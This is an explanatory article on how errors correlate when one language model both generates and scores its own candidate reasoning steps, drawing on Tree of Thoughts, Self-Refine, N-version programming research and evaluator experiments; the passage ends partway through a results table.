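# Correlated errors when a language model evaluates its own candidate thoughts

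## How one model proposes and judges its own thoughts

In self-evaluation, one language model both writes candidate answers and judges them. Many methods for hard problems depend on it. The model drafts several possible steps towards a solution and scores each one, and an ordinary program keeps the steps with the best scores. Nobody has to train a second model or write a checker for each new task. However, the model may overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make, in which case many of them will pass the check.

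A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To sample from the model, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, $\prod_i p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Because each draw is random, two runs on the same prompt can produce different texts.

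The model uses the same weights in every run, and only the prompt changes. If the prompt ends with "Possible next steps:", the likely continuations are steps, but if it asks whether some numbers can reach 24, they are verdicts. The same model can therefore act as both the generator, which proposes thoughts, and the evaluator, which scores, accepts or criticises them. Because the two roles share weights, a fact missing from the weights is missing in both.

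### Tree of Thoughts

Chain-of-thought prompting, an earlier technique, has a model write out a single sequence of intermediate steps before its answer, and a bad first step usually spoils everything after it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the sequence with a branching search, which requires four design decisions.

The designer first chooses what counts as a thought, meaning a unit of text that serves as an intermediate step towards a solution. A thought may be one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, one word in a crossword, or a paragraph-long plan in a writing task. It should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising samples, which rules out a whole book, yet big enough for the model to judge where it leads, which rules out a single token. The problem $x$ and the thoughts so far make up a state, $s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$.

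The generator then produces several candidate thoughts, each of which extends the state. It can sample them independently by running the same prompt several times, which suits long thoughts such as plans because separate samples will differ. For short thoughts, independent samples would often repeat one another, so the model instead lists different candidates in one reply to a "propose prompt".

The evaluator then scores the new states in one of two ways. With a value prompt, it rates each state alone, giving a number, say from 1 to 10, or a label such as sure, maybe or impossible. With a vote prompt, it compares several states and picks the most promising, which helps where quality is hard to grade in isolation. In the creative-writing task, the model writes five plans, votes five times among them, and continues from the winner. Programmers wrote the scoring rules for the chess computer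 Deep Blue, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its scores in training. Yao and colleagues instead let the language model reason in words to reach a score.

Last, a search algorithm uses the scores to choose which states to extend. Breadth-first search extends all the states it holds by one thought, keeps the $b$ best and drops the rest permanently. Depth-first search follows the most promising state until it reaches an answer or a score falls to a set threshold. It then abandons that branch and returns to the state above.

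### The numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13

Yao and colleagues illustrate their method with the Game of 24. A player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each exactly once, with any mix of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Their example uses 4, 9, 10 and 13.

The generator's prompt contains one worked example, which lists eight possible next steps for the numbers 2 8 8 14, followed by the new numbers, here 4 9 10 13. The model continues in the same format, writing lines such as "4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10 13 13)" and "10 - 4 = 6 (left: 6 9 13)".

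Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) reimplemented the method in *Framework of Thoughts* and printed the original prompts. The value prompt gives the evaluator eight worked examples and then only the remaining numbers, without the original four or the equation that produced the remaining ones. In the illustration for 10 13 13, the model tries (13 - 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, writes that "there is no way to obtain 24 with these big numbers", and ends with "impossible". The verdict is right, since no combination of those three numbers gives 24, although the model tried only two. For 6 9 13, a single trial, (13 - 9) × 6 = 24, would justify "sure".

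The program asks for each verdict three times and converts the labels to points. According to *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a walk-through of the original code, "sure" is worth 20 points, "likely" (the prompt's word for "maybe") 1 and "impossible" 0.001. The program adds up the points from the three replies, so a state can score from 0.003 to 60. Because "sure" is worth so much more than the other labels, a hopeless state with one mistaken "sure" and two verdicts of "impossible" gets about 20 points, while a solvable state with three verdicts of "likely" gets 3.

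The program keeps the five best states, and the generator extends each of them. From 6, 9 and 13, it can compute 13 - 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, or 13 - 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9 and cannot make 24. In the third round, 4 × 6 = 24 completes the puzzle, while 4 + 6 = 10 fails. Another prompt then has the model combine the three equations into one expression, (10 - 4) × (13 - 9) = 24. The evaluator receives the original numbers and the full expression only at this point, and judges whether the expression uses each number once and equals 24.

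This division of labour limits what the intermediate checks can catch. If the generator had mistakenly written 10 - 4 = 7, leaving 7 9 13, the evaluator would have judged the prospects of 7 9 13. Nothing in the evaluator's prompt could have exposed the mistake, so only the final check could have caught it.

The labels are also rougher than they look. One worked example in the value prompt labels 5 7 8 "likely", though those numbers cannot make 24. Another labels 5 6 6 "likely" with the comment that 24 cannot be obtained now, though 5 × 6 - 6 = 24. People wrote these examples, so they aren't evidence of a model's errors, but they show that the prompt sets a loose standard. The prompt for the final check includes 4 9 10 13 among its worked examples, with one correct solution and one wrong one, so this game is a poor test, though it works well as an illustration. A rough evaluator can still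 be very useful, since the method raised GPT-4's success rate on 100 harder games from 4% with chain-of-thought prompting to 74%.

### Self-Refine

Tree of Thoughts selects among rival candidates, while another family of methods keeps a single draft and revises it in a loop. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave this loop its standard form, using one model $\mathcal{M}$ with three prompts, for drafting, feedback and revision. The loop runs as follows, where $\|$ means joining texts end to end.

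1. The model drafts an answer to the input $x$: $y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \| x)$.
2. The model comments on the current draft: $fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \| x \| y_t)$.
3. If the comment meets a stop condition, the loop ends and returns $y_t$.
4. Otherwise the model revises: $y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$. The loop then goes back to step 2.

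In one of the paper's examples, the task is to sum the whole numbers from 1 to $N$. The first draft is a program that adds them one at a time in a loop. The feedback is that this is slow and should be replaced with the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which the revision uses. Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback like this, which identifies a specific part of the draft and a change to make, and their prompts include examples of it.

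The revision prompt contains every earlier draft and comment to help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The feedback prompt, as the equations define it, contains only the input and the latest draft. The loop may stop after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or on a signal that the model writes into its own feedback, such as a score. If the loop relies on that signal and the model finds nothing wrong with a faulty draft, that draft becomes the answer. Across seven tasks, the loop improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, with almost no gain in mathematics.

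### Checking inside a single trace

Both methods date from 2023 and need an outside program to switch between prompts. Newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, do much of the same work without one. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to write a long trace of working before they answer. In that trace, the model proposes a step, flags a possible error, recalculates and continues. *FoE* (2026), a study of such traces, defines a "reflection" as any passage in which the model explicitly verifies or questions its working. It takes the idea of written self-feedback from Madaan and colleagues.

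Models make these checks often. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the structure of 1,260 traces from five models on competition mathematics, science questions and argumentation. On average, the reasoning models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and finished answers 6.1 times. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that reflective steps often made up a third or more of all steps in mathematical traces from four open-weight models.

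Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label each recheck by its outcome, and roughly 85–95% confirmed the earlier result. Many of the confirmed steps were presumably correct, and the labels do not distinguish sound confirmations from mistaken ones, so this figure does not measure how often the checks missed errors.

An evaluator that checks a step inside a trace also has far more context than one in the Game of 24, which starts from just three numbers. In a trace, the text before the verdict includes all the reasoning that produced the step, along with any false assumptions it contains.

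### Two ways for a check to fail

However the roles are arranged, an evaluator can accept a wrong candidate (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). An unfinished thought counts as correct if it can still lead to a solution, so cutting off a promising branch is also a false rejection. The table sorts 100 candidates by whether they are correct and whether the evaluator accepts them, using invented numbers.

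| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | Correct acceptance: 78 | False rejection: 2 |
| **Candidate is wrong** | False acceptance: 8 | Correct rejection: 12 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that pass, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that fail, here 2 out of 80, or 2.5%. Overall, the evaluator gets 10 of its 100 verdicts wrong. If its mistakes were independent of the generator's, it would misjudge about 10% of the 20 wrong candidates, or 2 instead of 8. The errors are therefore correlated, meaning that the evaluator fails more often on cases where the generator has failed than it would if their errors were independent.

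Errors can be correlated in this sense simply because the evaluator is too lenient. An evaluator that accepts every candidate errs exactly when a candidate is wrong, no matter which model wrote it. To show that a model has particular trouble recognizing its own errors, an experimenter must also measure how often it accepts wrong answers from other models.

The breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts keeps the highest-scoring states at each level and builds its answer from the highest-scoring state at the end, so correctness affects the result only through the scores. If a wrong candidate outscores the right one, a wider search will not correct the error and may make matters worse by turning up more wrong candidates that happen to score well. Asking for each verdict three times averages out random errors, but a misjudgement rooted in the model's weights is likely to recur all three times.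 Yao and colleagues require only that the scores be approximately helpful. That is a reasonable standard for deciding which branch to explore next, provided a more exact method checks the result. If the same model also gives the final verdict, no later step will catch the errors it missed.

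## What a self-check is worth when its errors match the generator's

When a model makes the final check of its own answers, the errors that reach the user are the ones it both makes and accepts. Their number depends on how often the generator errs, how often the evaluator misses an error, and whether the two tend to happen on the same problems.

### The covariance term

For a problem $x$, let $t(x)$ be the chance that the generator's answer is wrong, and $f(x)$ the chance that the evaluator accepts the answer if it is wrong. The chance of an undetected error is then $t(x)f(x)$. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not assume independence.

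To get the rate over many problems, take the average, written $\mathbb{E}$. The covariance of $t$ and $f$ is by definition $\mathbb{E}[(t-\mathbb{E}[t])(f-\mathbb{E}[f])]$, which multiplies out to $\mathbb{E}[tf]-\mathbb{E}[t]\,\mathbb{E}[f]$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[tf] = \mathbb{E}[t]\,\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathrm{Cov}(t,f).$$

The first term is the rate of undetected error you would predict from the two averages alone. The covariance corrects that prediction. It is positive if the evaluator misses errors most often on the problems where the generator errs most, and negative if it misses them least often there.

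Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. On the easy half, the generator gets 10% of problems wrong and the evaluator accepts 10% of those wrong answers. On the hard half, both rates are 70%. Each rate averages 40%, and multiplying the two averages predicts undetected errors on 16% of problems. The true rate is the average of 1% and 49%, or 25%. The 9-point difference is the covariance between the two rates.

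Plain leniency shows up in the first term. If the evaluator accepts everything, $f(x)=1$ on every problem and the covariance is zero. A positive covariance may mean only that hard problems fool every evaluator. The covariance can also miss matching errors within a single problem, because $f(x)$ itself rises if the generator's most frequent wrong answer is also the most convincing one.

### Programs that failed together

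Software engineers studied this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams do not guarantee this. They imagined a population of programmers and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose program would fail on input $x$. If two programs come from random members of the population, the chance that both fail on a random input is

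$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

This is the earlier formula with $\theta$ in place of both $t$ and $f$. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally hard. Programmers who never speak to each other will therefore write programs with correlated failures if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins under varying conditions. If each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

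A small variance matters a great deal when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts failures by a factor of about 100, but the factor would be more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. On any input where more than half of the population of programs fails, adding programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

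Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a trusted reference program. The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

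Some of the shared faults came from misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

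In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against an expected 115. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 tests and the worst group on 419. Within each of the three programming languages, there were also 419 joint failures, so the vote apparently removed the failures peculiar to one program and left the shared ones.

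Errors are more correlated when they come from the same model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved 27% with three programs and 24% with five.

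These experiments pair one program with another, whereas self-evaluation pairs an answer with a verdict on it. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions built by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to checks on a single program. If engineers run one kind of check twice, the two runs together miss at least as many faults as independence predicts, because a fault that escaped once is probably hard for that check to detect. Two different kinds of check can miss fewer faults than independence predicts if each is strong where the other is weak. Writing an answer and judging one are different tasks, so the covariance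 need not be positive when the same model does both, and its sign and size have to be measured.

### Precision, gain and resampling

A user mostly wants to know how far to trust an answer that has passed. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the generator is right with probability $p$, and the evaluator accepts a share $\tau$ of correct answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, then

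$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\tau}{p\tau + (1-p)F}.$$

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as precision minus the generator's accuracy without a check, $p$. For the 100 candidates in the previous section's table, precision is 78/86, or about 91%, and the gain is about 11 points. The gain is positive exactly when $\tau > F$, because a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $\tau/F$.

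Lu and colleagues, who found the smallest gains when models checked themselves, had a particular use in mind. A program can keep sampling answers until the evaluator accepts one. For a single problem, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of ending with a correct answer when the program draws $N$ independent samples and returns a random accepted one:

$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr),$$

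where $s$ is the chance that the evaluator accepts any one sample. More samples raise only the second factor, the chance that something passes. Success on that problem therefore levels off at the precision on that problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already drawn attention to this weakness of resampling with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

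Lu and colleagues state the limit for precision pooled over a whole dataset, but it applies to each problem separately. For example, a dataset might have two equally common kinds of problem, with a generator that is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 10% on the second. If the evaluator accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, precision is about 95% on the first kind and 18% on the second, so unlimited resampling succeeds on about 56% of problems. Pooled precision is 67%, which is too high because pooling weights each problem by how often its answers pass, and answers to the easier problems pass more often. Resampling eventually returns an answer to every problem, so each problem should count equally. If the evaluator instead passed answers to hard problems more often, the pooled figure could be too low.

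Pooled gain can still be a good way to compare evaluators. Lu and colleagues actually resampled with 144 pairings of generator and evaluator, and pooled gain predicted the resulting improvement increasingly well as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten.

### Asking the same evaluator again

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and the evaluator accepts 95% of its correct answers. Half of the wrong answers are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and the evaluator accepts 5% of them. The other half are misconceptions, where the model has a false belief about the problem, and the evaluator accepts 95% of those. The table tracks 1,000 answers. Its last column shows the results if each check had an independent 50% chance of accepting any wrong answer, which is the evaluator's average acceptance rate for wrong answers.

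| | Answers | Pass one check | Pass all five | Pass all five, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 600 | 570 | 464 | 464 |
| **Slips** | 200 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| **Misconceptions** | 200 | 190 | 155 | 6 |
| **Precision** | 60% | 74% | 75% | 97% |

The first check removes nearly all the slips. After that, almost every remaining wrong answer is a misconception, which the evaluator accepts as often as a correct answer. Further checks therefore reject both at the same rate, and the ratio of correct answers to misconceptions stays at three to one. Four extra checks raise precision by one point and reject 106 correct answers. A majority vote among the five checks would keep nearly all the correct answers, but its precision would also be about 75%.

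With real evaluators, a majority vote can even lower precision. Iyengar shows that this happens on a given problem, in the limit of many samples, when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Using published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, drawing a judge at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The extra verdicts barely changed the share of problems solved.

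On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges did help. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and with 64 candidates per question, the share of questions solved rose by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast from pooled acceptance rates had predicted a 10-point rise because it didn't account for how the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. The judges were different models, so Iyengar's results show that judges can share errors without sharing weights, but they don't measure what happens when one model repeats its own verdict.

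### Picking the highest score

Tree of Thoughts ranks candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which adds another way to fail. Suppose that on some problem 5% of candidates are wrong but score above any correct one. A pool of 20 independent candidates contains at least one such candidate with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The program then returns a wrong answer, however many correct ones it also found.

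Suppose 60% of the candidates are correct, 35% are wrong with low scores, and 5% are wrong but score higher than any correct answer. The top candidate in a pool of $N$ is then correct if the pool contains a correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability $0.95^N - 0.35^N$. This probability is 60% for a single candidate, peaks at 81% with three, and falls to about 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. Selecting from a few candidates helps because it discards low-scoring wrong answers, but a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the evaluator overrates.

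The 5% has to be the rate of high-scoring wrong answers on the problem at hand. If these answers make up half of the candidates on a tenth of the problems and never occur on the rest, the overall rate is still 5%, but a pool of 20 contains at least one such answer on only about 10% of problems.

Iyengar proves in general that, as the pool grows, accuracy approaches the precision among candidates with the very highest scores, which may be far from the average precision of everything that passes. In the same data, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many weak evaluators reached 86–93% on MATH-500 but about 43% on GPQA, where filtering the candidates with a single judge's verdict did better. The same bias can affect searches that prune unfinished reasoning, and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a wider search can then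 lower accuracy.

### Can a self-check learn anything new?

A more radical objection is that a self-check is worthless in principle, because the verdict comes from the same weights as the answer. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a single-author preprint, formalizes a version of this objection using mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$.

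Let $T$ be whether the answer is correct, $G$ the answer itself, and $S$ the evaluator's score. A further variable, $Z$, marks the kinds of case in which generator and evaluator share a blind spot. The author assumes that, for anyone who knows $G$ and $Z$, the score carries no more information about correctness. It follows that

$$I(T;S \mid G) \le I(T;Z \mid G).$$

The proof is sound. By assumption, $S$ and $Z$ together carry no more information about correctness than $Z$ alone, and $S$ alone cannot carry more than the two together, so $S$ carries no more than $Z$. The same limit applies to any number of repeated critiques. If $Z$ carries no information about correctness, the limit is zero and the self-check is useless.

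But this result depends heavily on the assumptions. The slips and misconceptions above fit the main assumption exactly if $Z$ records whether an answer is a slip, because the evaluator treats all other answers alike. An observer who sees only the verdicts, and can't judge the answers directly, starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Knowing $Z$ would remove 0.32 bits, since every slip is wrong. One verdict removes about 0.21 bits, and repeated verdicts approach 0.32 without passing it. This limit is well above zero. It would be zero only if the blind spot were unrelated to correctness, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's definition of the blind spot as a region where errors are more common.

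If $Z$ includes the whole problem, the main assumption holds automatically whenever the problem and the answer together determine whether the answer is correct. The theorem then means only that a check cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so the inequality alone cannot show how much a particular self-check is worth.

The preprint's claim about confidence is better supported. Someone who treats the five passes in the table as independent evidence would multiply the initial odds of 1.5 to 1 by 0.95/0.50 five times and end up about 97% sure, when the right figure is 75%.

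A deeper problem with the objection is that mutual information ignores the computation needed to reach a conclusion. In mathematics, the problem and the proposed answer already determine whether the answer is correct. By this measure, even a perfect proof checker adds nothing for someone who has both, though mathematicians have good reason to use one. Suppose a model hastily answers that 8,051 is prime, then multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,051. It has received no new evidence, but the further computation found a factorization that the first attempt missed, so the model now has grounds to correct its answer. Further thought won't supply the date of an obscure treaty, however, if the date is neither in the weights nor derivable from anything that is.

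The preprint's author recommends a remedy that fits this distinction, which is to give the answer to the same model in a fresh conversation, without the reasoning that led to it. Deleting that reasoning cannot add evidence about the answer, so if the verdicts improve, the model already had what it needed to find the error, and the earlier text was preventing it from doing so.

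## The evaluator inside tree search

False rejections are harder to recover from in tree search than when a model checks finished answers. With finished answers, the generator can often produce the rejected answer again. In tree search, the evaluator judges unfinished work at every level, and the program acts on each judgment immediately.

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, notes that breadth-first search cannot recover a state it has dropped, so a false rejection also removes every solution reachable only through that state. A false acceptance takes one of the $b$ places in the beam, the set of states kept at each level, and can cause a false rejection by displacing a solvable state with a lower score. In depth-first search, a false acceptance mainly wastes time, because the program explores a hopeless branch before backing out.

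Some false rejections do no harm. The solution (10 - 4) × (13 - 9) from the earlier game can start with either subtraction, so the search can still succeed if the evaluator rejects one of them. If there is only one route, the risk of losing it grows with depth. Suppose the evaluator keeps the right state 90% of the time at each level, and its errors at different levels are independent. The route then survives three levels 73% of the time and ten levels only 35% of the time.

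Older search programs could often rule out such losses. The algorithm A*, for example, finds the shortest path to a solution if it never overestimates the remaining distance, and programmers can ensure this by calculating the estimate from a simplified version of the problem. A language model's score has no such guarantee. Sharon compared twelve designs for searching over thoughts and found none that calculated its estimates from the rules of the task, even where a program could check the final answer exactly.

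### A blind spot in both roles

The Game of 24 with the numbers 3 3 8 8 illustrates how one gap in a model's ability can make it fail at both proposing and evaluating thoughts. The only solution is 8 / (3 - 8/3). Subtracting 8/3 from 3 leaves 1/3, and dividing 8 by 1/3 gives 24. Of the 14 different first moves, only 8/3 can lead to 24.

A model that works almost entirely in whole numbers would generate moves such as 3 × 8 = 24 and 8 - 3 = 5, but rarely 8/3. If a sample did include 8/3, the same model would then have to evaluate the state 8/3, 3, 8. It would try a few sums and products, find nothing close to 24 and answer "impossible". Rounding can have the same effect. If the generator writes 8/3 as 2.67, the correct continuation gives 8 / (3 - 2.67), or about 24.24, and the evaluator may reject it for missing the target.

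This example is an illustration, not a measurement of any model, and a current model may recall the answer because the puzzle is well known. But it shows that correlated errors in a search can include false rejections as well as false acceptances. The evaluator rejects a correct thought for the same reason that the generator rarely proposes it. Replacing only one of them with a better model would not solve the puzzle, because the generator has to propose the correct state and the evaluator has to keep it.

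The state is legal because Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, define the game over the rational numbers, which include fractions. They count an average of 3,698 states in a game's full tree. A search that keeps five states per level explores only a small part of such a tree, so its success depends heavily on which states the model proposes and which it keeps.

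### Game of 24 and crosswords in 2023

Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts in May 2023 with GPT-4, then the strongest model available. They used games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard, from a set of 1,362 ranked by how long people took to solve them.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| **Direct answer** | 7.3% |
| **Chain of thought** | 4.0% |
| **Most common answer from 100 chains of thought** | 9.0% |
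| **Tree of Thoughts, beam of 1** | 45% |
| **Tree of Thoughts, beam of 5** | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already made the game unsolvable with their first equation. The search could discard such equations. A search generated about as much text as 100 chains of thought, and at least one of those 100 chains was correct in only 49% of games. Even a perfect checker choosing among the chains would therefore have solved fewer games than GPT-4 did by searching with its own imperfect evaluations.

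Widening the beam from one state to five added 29 points. The wider beam keeps a solvable state if the evaluator ranks it anywhere in the top five, instead of only if it ranks first. It also gives the generator more states to extend, so the gain doesn't measure evaluator errors alone.

The crossword experiment shows wrongful pruning in more detail. GPT-4 filled in 5×5 grids by depth-first search, with a limit of 100 steps. At each state, the program abandoned the branch if the evaluator judged any remaining clue impossible to fill. With this pruning, the search got 60% of words right and solved 4 of 20 games. Without it, the search got 41.5% of words right and solved 1 game.

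The verdicts therefore helped on the whole, but they also blocked some solutions. The search without pruning reached the complete solution in four games, though it returned the right grid in only one. The search with pruning could not solve three of those four games within its 100 steps.

When evaluating crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rejected valid but rare words. Yao and colleagues give the example of "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 mistook for a misspelling of "agenda". Crossing answers can spell out a word that the model would never propose, so the generator can produce a correct grid containing a word the model doesn't know. The evaluator can still reject the grid because of that word.

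### Changing one role at a time

These results don't separate the effects of the two roles, because GPT-4 performed both. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues report Game of 24 results with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one of the roles.

| | GPT-3.5 evaluates | GPT-4 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 generates** | 19% | 31% |
| **GPT-4 generates** | 64% | 74% |

The better generator added 43 to 45 points, while the better evaluator added 10 to 12. Yao and colleagues concluded that the generator was the bottleneck.

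The table also offers a rough test of whether models are especially bad at judging their own thoughts. If they are, the two pairings of a model with itself should have a lower total score than the two mixed pairings. The totals are nearly equal, at 93 points for the self-pairings and 95 for the mixed pairings. But with only 100 games per cell, the test could easily miss a penalty of several points. Both models also came from OpenAI and may miss many of the same errors, in which case swapping them would reveal little.

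Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, repeated the exercise on the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves with open-weight models, mainly Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In Knights and Knaves, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements.

When the larger model generated thoughts, the search solved 33.8% of the Game of 24 puzzles with the same model evaluating and 33.4% with the smaller one evaluating. When the smaller model generated, the search solved at most 1.9% with either evaluator, below the 2.3% that model solved by answering directly. In Knights and Knaves, the larger generator reached 52% with either evaluator, while the smaller one reached 20.5% when it evaluated its own thoughts and 21.3% when the larger model did. Again, self-evaluation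 shows no visible penalty, though both models belong to the same family.

The evaluator matters even though, according to the study's subtitle, larger models excel "in generation, not discrimination". When Chen, Wang and colleagues used Gemma 2B, a much smaller model from Google, as the evaluator, success with the large generator fell from 33.8% to 10.8%, about the same as chain of thought. They also simulated evaluators that had access to the solutions and chose correctly at a set rate, and success rose with that rate for every generator. Exchanging the 8B and 70B Llama models as evaluators made little difference, apparently because they were so similar in that role.

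Another test paired a simulated generator, which produced solvable states at a set rate, with three real models as evaluators. The three evaluators had nearly identical results in the Game of 24. Because the simulation produced the candidates, none of the models judged its own errors. The test therefore compares general skill at judging states and can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

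### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, asked how good an evaluator must be before tree search is worth using. They had CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, generate database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for grade-school mathematics problems. They compared tree search with reranking, which samples a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.

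The first experiment used simulated evaluators of different accuracy. Each had access to the correct result, but its score was reversed at random in a set share of cases. When the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than reranking. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and did better than reranking.

They then measured real evaluators on pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong. The table shows how often the correct program got the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

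| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeLlama-13B (the generator itself)** | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Only GPT-4 Turbo on mathematics reached 90%. In 25 of 50 sampled Bird pairs that CodeLlama ranked wrongly, it had preferred a query that would not run. Tree search with CodeLlama as both generator and evaluator answered 55.5% of the Spider questions and 13.3% of the Bird questions correctly, compared with 62.3% and 16.0% when CodeLlama wrote out its most likely answer. When a wrong partial program received a high score, the search committed to it and explored little else.

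CodeLlama's low scores do not show that it had particular trouble with its own errors, because the GPT models were also more capable in general. The 90% threshold also needs some care, because the simulated mistakes were random and therefore unrelated to the generator's. Real mistakes cluster on certain problems, so an evaluator with the same average accuracy could be more or less useful depending on whether the generator could otherwise have solved those problems. The threshold also comes from a single generator and two kinds of task.

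Their search had the generator complete each partial program and then scored the completions, because models had struggled to judge partial programs in a preliminary study. This made tree search at least 10 to 20 times slower than the alternatives.

### Self-critique against an exact checker

Replacing an evaluator with a program that makes no errors is a direct way to measure how much the evaluator's errors hurt results. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 on four tasks. GPT-4 proposed a complete solution, criticised it in a separate query, and tried again until it accepted a solution or reached a limit of 15 rounds. In the comparison runs, an exact checker judged the solutions instead and returned only whether each was correct.

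Besides the Game of 24, the tasks were graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours, and Blocksworld, which requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with its terms replaced by unrelated words. The first three columns below show the share of 100 problems solved, and the last two show GPT-4's error rates in a separate test of its verdicts.

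| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Exact checker | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game of 24** | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| **Graph colouring** | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| **Blocksworld** | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| **Mystery Blocksworld** | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

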